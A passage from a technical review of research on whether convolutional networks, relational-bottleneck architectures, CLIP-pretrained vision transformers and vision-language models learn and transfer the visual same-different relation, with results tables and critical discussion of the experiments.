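- **Rectangles**, which differ in width or height, sometimes by only four pixels.
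- **Straight lines**, which differ in length, again by as little as four pixels.
- **Connected squares**, which touch at a corner. "Different" pairs join at opposite corners.
- **Connected circles**, a large one and a small one stacked vertically. "Different" pairs have the order reversed.

AUC was between 0.7 and 0.8 for rectangles and at most 0.7 for the rest. The networks still judged position almost perfectly on all four families. Most of their same-different errors were high "same" scores for objects that differed. The transformer from Tartaglini and colleagues that labelled nearly every pair of connected circles "same" also erred in this direction.

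### What the failures show

None of the test squiggles appeared in training, so the networks can't have passed by memorising particular shapes. Their method works for squiggles in general, but a method that could compare any two objects should also work for polygons with coloured outlines. Both outlines in an image have the same colour, so the colour doesn't affect whether the shapes match or where they are. Yet ResNet-50's AUC is at least 0.8 for black outlines and at most 0.7 for coloured ones, so its answer must depend on how the shapes look as well as on whether they match.

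Puebla and Bowers conclude that the networks learned a rule tied to the pixel statistics of the training images, such as line thickness and colour, rather than the abstract relation. The results on Random colour and Filled support this most directly, because these sets change how the Irregular polygons are drawn but leave the shapes just as easy to tell apart.

The inference still assumes that the network represents the new objects well enough to compare them. Fine-tuning on black squiggles might have ruined its ability to represent coloured ones, for example. Puebla and Bowers have some evidence against this, because the results were similar when they froze the pretrained layers and trained only the classifier.

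For several other families, perception is a more plausible alternative explanation for the failures. Two "different" squiggles are unrelated outlines, but two "different" objects in the Lines, connected squares and connected circles families are mirror images. Squiggle training rarely if ever includes mirror images labeled "different", and pretraining may have taught the network to ignore orientation. If a network represents an object and its mirror image almost identically, even a perfect comparison of the two representations will produce the answer "same", which is the error the networks tended to make. Baker and colleagues offer a similar explanation for AlexNet's answers on rectangles, which have few local features to tell them apart.

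The results from richer training strengthen this reply. After training on nine families, the relation network no longer failed because of colour or fill. The two families it failed on were Lines, which includes mirror images, and Arrows, where both objects contain the same parts. The clearest evidence for a rule tied to drawing style therefore comes from networks trained on only one style.

But perception can't easily explain all of these failures. ResNet-152 still did poorly on coloured outlines after training on the other nine families. In the last of these experiments, the networks had trained on Lines and separated its "same" and "different" pairs well, so they could distinguish those mirror images. Adding a horizontal line to each figure, which turns it into a pair of connected squares, made their performance collapse. Perception could explain this only if the networks had learned to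 distinguish left from right for one figure but not for a close variant of it. That's possible, but it would mean that what they learned was quite specific.

The position task shows that the networks can find the objects, but they could do that without representing the shapes in any detail. A better control would show the network one object at a time and train it to tell the object from its mirror image. If it succeeded at that and still failed on pairs, poor shape perception would be unlikely to explain the failure.

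Puebla and Bowers did not test people on these images either. *MindSet* reissued the ten families in 2024 as a benchmark with white lines on black. It asserts that people can judge any patterns as same or different, with the same proviso that they can perceive them. Gupta and colleagues used ten such tasks in their 2025 meta-learning experiments, so the choice of families still affects conclusions about CNNs.

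### Giving each object its own network

Puebla and Bowers also tried a Siamese network, in which two copies of one ResNet each process one object. Kim and colleagues had not tested their version of this network on new kinds of objects.

After training on irregular polygons alone, the Siamese network with ResNet-50 had an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 on Arrows and at most 0.7 on Scrambled and Lines. The one with ResNet-152 also failed on Random colour. After training on all nine families other than the squiggles, AUC on connected squares was between 0.8 and 0.9 with the objects in separate images, compared with at most 0.7 when they shared one image. This suggests that ResNet can represent which way round the squares are, and that much of the earlier difficulty came from having to keep two objects apart. Separating the objects is not enough, though, because the Siamese networks still did not generalise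 perfectly.

A more recent study found much weaker generalisation. In *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, a poster at the Vision Sciences Society meeting, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a twin network made of two AlexNets pretrained on ImageNet. The objects varied in colour, texture and shape. In each of three conditions, one property was irrelevant and a "same" pair could match on either of the other two. People learned the same tasks from 256 trials.

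The researchers then tested new values of the trained properties, such as colours that had not appeared before. The twin network reached an accuracy of .62 for colour and texture, and no more than .55 otherwise. People scored about .8, slightly better than at the end of their training.

AlexNet was one of the older designs that did poorly in Messina and colleagues' experiments, so these scores may reflect its limits more than those of twin networks in general. The order of difficulty is still informative, because the twin network learned best when shape was irrelevant, while people learned best in the two conditions where shape mattered.

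## Architectures that build in the comparison of objects

Kim and colleagues' Siamese network learned the same-different task easily because the experimenters had separated the objects for it. But its final classifier still received the features of both objects, so it could also learn rules about particular shapes. Since 2020, several groups have designed networks whose final layers receive only measurements of how similar the objects are. Some of these networks also find the objects in the image by themselves.

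### What a relation matrix keeps and discards

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, call this constraint the relational bottleneck. They define it as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from the perceptual part of a system to the part that reasons. Most designs use inner products to do this. An encoder turns each object i into a vector xᵢ, and the network computes one number for every pair of objects:

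Rᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ

The resulting grid of numbers is the relation matrix. The later layers receive R but not the vectors.

Suppose the encoder represents a circle as (1, 0), a star as (0.6, 0.8) and a square as (0, 1). Two objects then give these four numbers:

| Objects | R₁₁ | R₁₂ | R₂₁ | R₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two stars | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle and star | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
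| Circle and square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A pair of circles produces the same matrix as a pair of stars, so anything the later layers learn from pairs of circles also applies to pairs of stars, even if no star appeared in training.

These vectors all have length 1. If the encoder represented some other shape as (2, 0), two copies of it would give four 4s, and a little information about the object would get through. The matrix still settles whether the objects match, because adding the two diagonal entries and subtracting the other two gives the squared distance between the vectors:

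R₁₁ + R₂₂ − R₁₂ − R₂₁ = |x₁ − x₂|²

This is zero only when the vectors are identical. Because each entry of R already multiplies one object's features by the other's, a weighted sum of the entries can separate "same" from "different", which no weighted sum of pixels can do.

The encoder, rather than the relational bottleneck, determines which differences between objects show up in the vectors. The bottleneck also leaves open whether the later layers require an exact match or tolerate some distance between vectors, so a network that has one may still be measuring graded similarity.

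### Networks that receive one object at a time

The earliest of these designs is the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) introduced in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*. Each object is a separate 32×32-pixel image of one Unicode character. An encoder turns the image into a vector, and the network stores this vector in memory next to a second vector written by a controller, a recurrent network that never receives the images. When the next object arrives, the network takes the inner product of its vector with every stored object vector. It uses these scores to retrieve a weighted mix of the controller's stored vectors, plus a confidence value that rises with the inner product.

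In the same-different task, the memory holds only one entry when the second object arrives. Because the weights must sum to 1, this entry gets a weight of 1 whether or not the objects match. The controller can therefore distinguish matches from mismatches only by the confidence value.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen trained the ESBN on problems made from two characters, which can form only four ordered pairs, and tested it on problems made from the other 98 characters. Its accuracy was at least 95 per cent. Transformers, relation networks and several other designs failed to generalise from so few characters.

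Later tests showed that the ESBN was sensitive to the position of shapes and to single-pixel differences between images. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, found that it stayed at chance on SVRT squiggles unless each squiggle was in the centre of its image. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, then trained it on centred squiggles, and it generalised perfectly to every other family of centred shapes. They also tested the trained network on pairs of random-noise images. It assigned "same" a probability of almost 1 when the images were identical, but almost 0 when they inverted a single pixel in one image.

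Puebla and Bowers call this a shortcut, since the network compares whole canvases rather than objects. The term fits the network's perception, but the comparison itself is very general, because it works on noise that looks like nothing in the training set. The ESBN lacks a representation of a shape that stays the same when the shape moves.

*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet), which drops the memory. CoRelNet computes the whole relation matrix at once, rescales each row to sum to one, and passes the result to a small ordinary network. The rescaling removes the leak described above, because for two identical objects all four entries of the matrix are now one half, whatever the length of the objects' vectors.

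CoRelNet was trained on shapes called pentominoes and tested on hexominoes and striped shapes. On hexominoes, it judged sameness with 94.7 per cent accuracy and an ordinary transformer with 96.3, so the bottleneck brought no benefit there. The bottleneck helped greatly when the rule combined several comparisons. In one task, the network had to decide whether two rows of three objects followed the same pattern, such as AAB. CoRelNet scored 97.7 per cent and the transformer 50.3.

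Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built the bottleneck into the transformer itself. The Abstractor keeps the attention weights but replaces the value vectors, which carry the objects' features, with vectors called symbols. The output for object i is then

Aᵢ = Σⱼ weight(i, j) sⱼ

A symbol sⱼ identifies an object, for example by its place in the sequence, without describing it. With the vectors above and no further scaling, two circles give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the output is halfway between their symbols. With a circle and a star, the circle's weights are about 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for the star, so its output is closer to its own symbol. Several heads can work in parallel, so one might compare colour and another shape. Stacking the layers also lets the network compare relations with each other, as RMTS requires. *Learning Hierarchical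 Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) describes another way to compare relations, in which layers that compute inner products alternate with layers that detect patterns among those products.

### Networks that find the objects

In an ordinary same-different image, a network has to separate the objects before it can compare them. *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) presents OCRA, a model that does this with slot attention. The network starts with six random vectors called slots. In each of three rounds, the slots compete for every position in the image, and each slot updates itself from the positions it wins. Before any reasoning task, the researchers train the slot-attention part of the model to reconstruct images from the slots, which encourages each slot to cover one object.

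OCRA then makes two vectors from each slot, one for the object's appearance and one for its position. For every pair of objects, it takes the inner product of the appearance vectors, adds the two position vectors to identify the pair for later layers, and passes the results to a transformer.

Webb, Mondal and Cohen removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which mattered. They trained each version on an RMTS task made from five characters and tested it on 95 others, where chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

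| Version of OCRA | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85.3 |
| Slots go straight to the transformer, with no inner products | 74.8 |
| A learned network replaces the inner product | 63.6 |
| Slots without the reconstruction training | 58.7 |
| A 4-by-4 grid of patches replaces the slots | 56.6 |
| A learned layer reduces each pair to one number | 50.7 |
| No separate appearance and position vectors | 50.3 |

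The version that reduces each pair to a single learned number scored at chance, even though it passes on as little information as the complete model. Limiting the information is therefore not enough, and the number has to come from multiplying the objects' features together, as an inner product does. The version without built-in inner products did better than most of the others, perhaps because a transformer's attention computes them anyway.

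OCRA makes a vector for every pair of objects, and its transformer compares every pair of those vectors, so the number of comparisons grows with the fourth power of the number of objects. In *Slot Abstractors*, Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) send the slots through Abstractor layers instead, and the number grows only with the square. For ten objects, that is on the order of 100 comparisons rather than 10,000. Mondal et al. report that the model can handle problems with more than 100 objects.

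The Guided Attention Model for Reasoning (GAMR), which Vaishnav and Serre published in 2023, processes an image in several steps. At each step, a recurrent controller produces a query, an attention mechanism extracts the parts of the image that match the query, and the model stores the result in memory as a vector. A learned network much like a relation network then combines the stored vectors. GAMR builds in the search for objects but has no relational bottleneck, because the features of the objects reach the final layers.

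Glimpse-based Active Perception (GAP), the method in *Mind the Gap* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2024), is inspired by human eye movements and doesn't try to isolate whole objects. It first measures how much each small patch differs from its eight neighbours, which picks out places such as corners. It then takes a close-up of the most distinctive place, blocks out that area, and moves to the next most distinctive place, repeating this a fixed number of times. This produces a sequence of close-ups and a matching sequence of locations.

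In the best version, an Abstractor processes both sequences. The close-ups determine the attention weights, and the locations serve as the symbols. The output for a corner of one squiggle is a weighted average of the locations of similar-looking corners. If the second squiggle is a copy, every corner should have a match at the same distance and in the same direction, whatever the shape. This plausibly explains why the method might generalise, though Kolner and colleagues did not test the explanation in this form.

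### New characters and new drawing styles

Kolner and colleagues compared these models on two tests. In the first, the networks learned from five characters and then judged 95 new ones. In the second, they learned from the squiggles of SVRT problem 1 and then judged Puebla and Bowers's 13 other families of shapes, such as filled polygons and arrows. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Same-different, new characters | RMTS, new characters | Same-different, 13 new families |
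|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 66.6 | 49.9 | 71.2 |
| GAMR | 83.5 | 72.2 | 79.8 |
| OCRA | 87.9 | 85.3 | 73.9 |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 72.8 |
| Transformer, whole image | 55.9 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Abstractor, whole image | 70.9 | 51.3 | 66.2 |
| GAP with transformer | 76.4 | 62.2 | 76.3 |
| GAP with Abstractor | 97.7 | 96.3 | 89.6 |

The Slot Abstractor was almost perfect on new characters but barely better than ResNet on new families. A likely cause is that its slots learned to represent shapes from SVRT images alone, so they may represent filled polygons or arrows badly, which would limit the comparison that follows. Its average on new families may also leave out coloured outlines, because the pretrained slots accept only grey images, but one family out of 13 could not account for a gap this large.

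GAP with the Abstractor clearly performed best, and the table suggests that both parts contributed. Replacing the Abstractor with a transformer lowered the score on the new families by 13 points, and giving the Abstractor the whole image instead of glimpses lowered it by 23. Performance was fairly even across the families but slightly lower on straight lines and rectangles, where the differences can be tiny, so limited perception could explain those errors.

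This result weakens Puebla and Bowers's conclusion from their 2024 comparison that current architectures can't abstract relations from separated objects. Their study did not include GAP, though it did include harder tasks.

Puebla and Bowers used the same-different task and three others. In match-to-sample, the network chooses which of two shapes matches a third. The second-order task is the two-pair version of relational match-to-sample (RMTS) that Lepori and colleagues used. In Puebla and Bowers's RMTS task, the image contains three pairs, and the network chooses which of the lower two shows the same relation as the top one. OCRA's original test was easier because the model scored one candidate pair at a time.

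Each network learned a task from squiggles, and the table gives its average accuracy on the 13 other families. The recurrent attention model is by Adeli and colleagues, who also call it OCRA.

| Model | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order | RMTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Adeli's recurrent attention model | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| OCRA | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
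| Slots with a relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Recurrent vision transformer | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Vision transformer pretrained with CLIP | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |

Separating the objects helped most in match-to-sample, where every such model beat ResNet-50 by at least 16 points, excluding the CLIP transformer, which has no special mechanism for objects. Most of this advantage disappeared in the second-order task. Some of the low scores don't measure transfer, because the recurrent transformer and the slot model with a relation network never learned the second-order or RMTS tasks, even on squiggles.

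OCRA's decline is more revealing. Match-to-sample only requires a network to pick the shape more similar to the sample, and Puebla and Bowers point out that a general sense of similarity is enough for that. The same-different task also requires a threshold, and a threshold that suits squiggles may be wrong for solid polygons if the encoder represents all solid polygons in much the same way. RMTS requires two or more such judgements to be right at once. OCRA's scores of 83, 74 and 63 are what one would expect from a network that measures graded similarity on a scale that shifts with drawing style. The study didn't test this explanation directly, for example by resetting the threshold for each family.

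The two best models on RMTS, GAMR and the CLIP transformer, have no relational bottleneck. OCRA, which has one, scored the same as ResNet-50. On these images, the quality of the object representations seems to have mattered more than restricting what the later layers receive.

Puebla and Bowers also checked which pixels influenced the answers. In most of the models built to separate objects, these pixels lay mainly on the objects rather than the background, even for unfamiliar families. The models seem to have located the objects but misclassified the relation between them. Richer training did not solve this. When GAMR, ResNet-50 and the CLIP transformer were trained on nine families and tested on four more, transfer clearly improved only for match-to-sample.

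### Is the relation learned or assumed?

A network with a built-in comparison can seem a poor test of whether networks learn the same-different relation, because its designers have already supplied most of that relation. Kerg and colleagues' own experiments considerably support this objection. They left CoRelNet's encoder with its random starting weights and trained only the layers after the matrix, and the network still generalised to new characters. The encoder only needs to give different characters different vectors, which a random one nearly always does. Puebla and Bowers likewise found that training hardly changed the ESBN's encoder.

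Another of Kerg and colleagues' experiments made the comparison itself learnable. Instead of multiplying xᵢ by xⱼ directly, the network first transformed each vector with its own learned matrix:

Rᵢⱼ = (W₁xᵢ) · (W₂xⱼ)

If training made W₁ and W₂ both equal to the identity matrix, this would be the original inner product. Training did not do so, and the networks generalised less well. So for these networks the symmetric comparison came from the designers. Altabaa and colleagues allow separate transformations because relations such as "greater than" need them, but their software includes an option to force the two to be equal.

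The objection is weaker for images that need more perceptual processing. When Kerg and colleagues gave each character a distracting background colour, the random encoder did poorly because it could not filter out irrelevant differences. Even a trained encoder struggled. OCRA and GAP also have to learn how to represent shapes that move around the image. In those cases, the designers built in the comparison but not the representations to be compared, and the experiments above suggest that forming those representations is much of the problem.

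The bottleneck may also discard information that vision needs. A relation matrix can show that two animals match but not that they are dogs. CoRelNet has only one number per pair, so it cannot show in what respect two objects match. In a four-way task of judging whether colour and shape each matched, it scored 47.2 per cent on new shapes, compared with 89.1 per cent for a transformer. Several Abstractor heads could provide more numbers per pair, but these would still not show what the objects are.

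Altabaa and colleagues accept that many real tasks are only partly relational and propose a second route that carries object features around the bottleneck. This restores the information but also lets the network learn rules about particular objects again. When Kerg and colleagues fed the object vectors to CoRelNet's final layers alongside the matrix, generalisation to new objects got worse.

Webb, Frankland and colleagues reply that brains may have a similar constraint. They cite evidence that parietal cortex represents abstract structure while temporal cortex represents particular people, places and things. The hippocampus, which can form new associations quickly, might link the two much as the ESBN's memory does. They also report that the ESBN learned to count as children do, slowly up to about five and then rapidly, whereas a transformer took about the same time to learn each new number.

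The anatomical evidence is suggestive at best. Webb, Frankland and colleagues acknowledge that some patients with hippocampal damage reason normally, and that people's reasoning depends partly on its content, which a strict bottleneck would prevent. They suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some object information through. Even if brains do work this way, evolution may have supplied the constraint, in which case the comparison would be partly innate in people too. That would make these networks better models of human vision without showing that a network can discover the relation from images. Gupta and colleagues' meta-learning results bear more directly on that question, because their CNNs had no built-in comparison.

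## Pretrained vision transformers that transfer the relation to new kinds of image

In 2023, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer that transferred the same-different judgement from black squiggles to photographs, although it had no slots, relation matrix or other part designed for comparing objects. The model had been pretrained with CLIP and learned the task from 6,400 images of squiggles. Its accuracy on photographs, handwritten characters and coloured shapes was above 96 per cent. The same transformer did far worse with ImageNet pretraining.

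### Four kinds of object

The squiggles in this experiment come from the SVRT's program, drawn with outlines three pixels thick instead of one so that they stay visible at a small size. The characters come from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in many alphabets. The other two kinds of object are coloured, textured shapes and photographs of real things. Each image contains two objects, both 64 pixels square, placed randomly on a white background 224 pixels wide.

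The researchers compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, the Base-size vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. Each network started with random, ImageNet-pretrained or CLIP-pretrained weights. They trained every version on one kind of object at a time and tested it on unfamiliar objects of all four kinds. They chose the learning rate and other settings by accuracy on new objects of the training kind, so they did not tune the networks for transfer to the other kinds. Each score is the median of five training runs.

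### Transfer after CLIP pretraining

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column averages the three kinds of object that the network did not train on.

| Network | Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
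| ViT-B/16 | Shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 | 68.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 72.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Squiggles | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Characters | 82.1 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Shapes | 56.0 | 78.1 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 | 67.6 |

The transformer transferred best after training on squiggles. Its accuracy then fell by less than three percentage points on every other kind of object, although one of its five runs did much worse. After training on characters, it still did well on shapes and photographs but was close to chance on squiggles. After training on shapes, it judged photographs perfectly but scored 55 per cent on characters and exactly 50 per cent on squiggles. The results were much the same after training on photographs.

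Transfer therefore worked mainly in one direction. A likely reason is that a network can compare coloured shapes or photographs by colour and texture, but must compare squiggles by outline.

ResNet-50 transferred worse than the transformer after training on squiggles, but better after training on characters or shapes. After training on characters, ResNet-50 scored 82 per cent on squiggles, compared with 55 per cent for the transformer.

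Some of the low scores come from a badly placed threshold. The character-trained transformer had an AUC of 0.93 on squiggles, even though it mislabelled nearly half the images. The shape-trained and photograph-trained transformers had AUCs of only 0.62 and 0.63 on squiggles, so a better threshold would not have helped them much. ResNet-50 had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.83 after the same training. The transformer has a clear lead over ResNet-50 only after squiggle training.

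### The harder families of shapes

Tartaglini and colleagues also tested the squiggle-trained CLIP transformer on Puebla and Bowers's families. Its AUC was perfect or nearly perfect on seven of the first nine, including coloured outlines and filled polygons, on which ResNet-50 had done badly. The objects in these families vary in size, unlike the training squiggles.

The two exceptions were Arrows and Lines. On Lines, where "different" objects are mirror images, the AUC was below 0.5. The transformer labelled nearly every image of rectangles, straight lines and connected squares "same", as it did for connected circles. Its AUC was at chance on connected squares and slightly above chance on rectangles and straight lines.

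These results may be closer than they appear to those of Puebla and Bowers's 2024 comparison, in which a CLIP-pretrained transformer averaged only 72.7 per cent on all 13 families. That figure is an accuracy rather than an AUC. If the transformer of Tartaglini and colleagues scored 100 per cent accuracy on the seven families it handled well and 50 per cent on the other six, it would average about 77 per cent.

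### Networks pretrained on ImageNet

ViT-B/16 has nearly four times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the researchers added two controls for size. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network with 89 million weights, about as many as ViT-B/16, and DeiT-S is a transformer with 22 million, about as many as ResNet-50. The table gives each ImageNet-pretrained network's average accuracy on the three kinds of object it did not train on. These figures differ from the published averages, which also include grey versions of the images or the kind of object the network trained on.

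| Trained on | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-S | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 61.3 | 56.4 | 53.5 | 59.9 |
| Characters | 61.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| Shapes | 66.5 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| Photographs | 65.9 | 62.6 | 59.7 | 63.0 |

None of these networks came close to the CLIP transformer's 97.8 per cent, although they had learned the task they trained on. ViT-B/16, for example, scored 95 per cent on new squiggles but only 58 per cent on shapes. A high score on new objects of the kind used in training is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will transfer the relation to other kinds.

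Squiggles were the best training set for the CLIP transformer, but the worst for every network in this table. The paper's claim that abstract shapes produce the strongest transfer holds only with certain kinds of pretraining.

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the number of weights or the amount of pretraining data. The results for transfer between shapes and photographs support this conclusion. After training on shapes, the two transformers scored 99 and 95 per cent on photographs, compared with 87 for ConvNeXt-B and 84 for ResNet-50. But architecture had little consistent effect on the overall averages, and after training on squiggles all four networks scored far below the CLIP transformer.

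A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet can transfer the relation broadly. When the researchers filled the training shapes with plain grey, removing colour and texture but keeping the shapes solid, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 88 per cent on characters and 97.5 on photographs, but only 58 on squiggles. The CLIP transformer had a small advantage after the same training, scoring 93, 100 and 56 respectively.

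### Rendered objects with different pixels

The rendered images test whether a network relies on exact pixel matches. They show pairs drawn from 16 three-dimensional objects, such as a mug and a rubber duck, on a table. Each object has its own random rotation, and 11 of the 16 look different from different sides. The camera angle also varies, and one object may partly hide the other.

The CLIP transformers reached median accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent without any training on rendered images. The "up to 90%" in the paper's introduction matches the top of this range. The discussion gives "up to 95%" for the squiggle-trained transformer, but this figure is less well documented because the discussion does not identify the runs or images that produced it. It could come from the best single run, or from an easier version of the test in which both objects have the same rotation.

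The CLIP ResNets did not transfer consistently to these images, though they did fairly well on the flat ones. This suggests they relied more on matching pixels. Among the other networks, only the ImageNet transformers trained on shapes or photographs showed some transfer.

The test gives good evidence that the CLIP transformer does not need identical pixels. It is weaker evidence that the transformer compares shapes, because the 16 objects also differ in colour and texture, and a mug keeps its colour when it turns. The transformers trained on shapes or photographs did well here despite performing at chance on squiggles, so a network can evidently pass this test without a comparison that works for outlines.

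### How much fine-tuning adds

CLIP pretraining might already have taught the transformer to distinguish "same" from "different" images, so that fine-tuning only attached the labels. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by keeping all the pretrained weights fixed and training only a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the network's output. The table compares these probes with the fully fine-tuned transformer, again in per cent.

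| Trained on | Probe, training kind | Probe, other three kinds | Fine-tuned, other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 81.9 | 53.2 | 97.8 |
| Characters | 94.4 | 53.9 | 82.0 |
| Shapes | 99.9 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Photographs | 100 | 56.9 | 72.6 |

CLIP's output contains information about sameness before any fine-tuning, since a linear probe can use it to tell whether new objects of the training kind are the same. Such probes rarely work on other kinds. The main exception is the probe trained on shapes, which scored 90 per cent on photographs. Probes on CLIP ResNet-50 scored between 62 and 86 per cent on the training kind and close to chance on almost all other kinds.

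For squiggles, fine-tuning raised the transfer score by about 45 points. So either the pretrained output has no single linear boundary that separates "same" from "different" for every kind of object, or training on squiggles does not find it. Fine-tuning seems to build a more general judgement from information that CLIP represents differently for each kind of object.

Pretraining still matters, because fine-tuning the ImageNet transformer on the same squiggles produced little transfer. The probes also used only the network's final output, and an earlier layer might already hold a more general representation that is hard to detect in the output.

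Fine-tuning on squiggles also lowered the average cosine similarity between the CLIP transformer's outputs for two squiggle images from 0.94 to 0.28, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Tartaglini and colleagues have no clear explanation for these opposite changes and warn that their method of measurement may be at fault.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares "rich" multi-layer perceptrons, whose internal features change substantially during training, with "lazy" ones, whose features change little. The task was PSVRT, with patterns the networks had not seen. Rich networks generalised after training on far fewer patterns, and their accuracy stayed perfect as the images grew, while that of lazier networks fell. A linear probe is an extreme case of lazy learning, so its poor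 transfer fits this result. The comparison with pretrained transformers is only suggestive, because these perceptrons are much simpler.

### Possible reasons for the transfer

Tartaglini and colleagues suggest four reasons for the CLIP transformer's success: the volume of CLIP's data, its diversity, its captions, and attention between distant parts of the image. They did not run experiments to isolate any of these, but some of their other results are relevant.

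CLIP was pretrained on 400 million images, nearly 30 times the 14 million used in ViT-B/16's ImageNet pretraining. The number of images alone can't explain the transfer, because CLIP ResNet-50 was pretrained on the same data and did worse after squiggle training. The ImageNet models also show little benefit from more images. ViT-B/16 was pretrained on more than ten times as many images as DeiT-S and has about four times as many weights, but their averages differ by less than five points, and DeiT-S did better after character training. A benefit might still appear only at CLIP's scale.

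The effect of diversity is harder to assess. Fang and colleagues argued in 2022 that CLIP's varied training data explains its robustness on other tasks. But CLIP's dataset is both larger and more varied than ImageNet, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of size.

The captions might help because some contain phrases such as "same", "different" or "two of". Tartaglini and colleagues cite as evidence that the probes succeeded on the kind of image they were trained on. This evidence is weak because they did not report probes on ImageNet networks for comparison. If CLIP had learned a general distinction between "same" and "different" from captions, we would also expect the probes to transfer to new kinds of image. DINOv2 provides a more direct test because it was pretrained without captions.

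Attention between distant patches is not enough on its own. Trained from random weights, ViT-B/16 scored only 55 per cent on new characters and 77 per cent on new photographs, below ResNet-50 on both. It clearly outperformed ResNet-50 only on coloured shapes, where it scored 93 per cent. The transformer pretrained on ImageNet also had long-range attention but failed to transfer the relation from squiggles.

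An early experiment tested whether patch boundaries make it harder for a transformer to compare objects. The researchers placed photographed objects exactly on the patch grid, so that each patch of one object had a counterpart at the same place in its copy. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 classified new photographs perfectly with or without this alignment. On shapes, it scored 86 per cent after training on aligned photographs and 91 per cent after training on unaligned ones. Alignment also reduced the number of possible arrangements for each pair from about 100 million to fewer than 100, and this loss of variety may have outweighed any benefit from easier comparison.

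The best-supported explanation is that attention and CLIP pretraining help in combination. But the researchers controlled for network size only with ImageNet pretraining. The CLIP transformer is much larger than CLIP ResNet-50, and its size may account for part of its lead.

### Newer encoders and vision-language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of this transfer test on newer image encoders such as DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) or SigLIP 2, which learns from images and captions. Recent studies have instead tested vision-language models, usually on related tasks.

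In the closest task, a model judges whether two photographs show the same object. *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) labelled different views of one household object "same" and two similar-looking objects, such as white vases with slightly different shapes, "different". On 1,000 new pairs, GPT-4o scored 92.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 89.1. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 3 billion weights, scored 70.4.

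Training Qwen2.5-VL on the researchers' collection of 561,000 pairs raised its score to 88.9. On unfamiliar subjects, its accuracy rose from 74 to 93 per cent for pairs of animals or plants but barely changed for landmarks. A smaller model, InternVL3.5, gained six points on household objects and got slightly worse on animals and plants.

These results show that large models can often judge sameness when the pixels differ. But each object has its own image, so the model does not have to separate two objects before comparing them. The meaning of "same" also differs between the household pairs, where it means one physical object, and the animal pairs, where it means one species. The improvement on animals may therefore come more from better perception of detail than from a stricter comparison.

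Squiggles remain hard for some newer models. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a shape in one image and asked the model which of four shapes in another image matched it. Chance accuracy is 25 per cent. They also compared the model's internal states for the marked shape with those for each option and took the most similar option as the answer.

| Model | Familiar shapes, model's answer | Squiggles, model's answer | Squiggles, internal states |
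|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 54.1 | 29.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93.5 | 48.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 99.7 | 57.1 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.6 | 30.5 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.7 | 40.2 | 89.3 |

The last column is somewhat optimistic because it uses each model's best layer. Even so, the models clearly encoded information about the squiggles that they did not use. Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models match shapes by name, which works for a star but not for a squiggle. When they trained the smallest Qwen model to label each squiggle with the name of an ordinary object, its accuracy rose from 29 to 86 per cent. Asking the largest Qwen model to reason step by step lowered its squiggle score from 57 to 38, apparently because it relied on inaccurate descriptions.

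*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) supports this account. The models it tested matched silhouettes of recognisable objects more accurately than abstract shapes. A second model given only a written description of the shapes did about as well as the model given the images, or slightly worse. Matching names or descriptions is a shortcut that can fail when two different shapes fit the same words.

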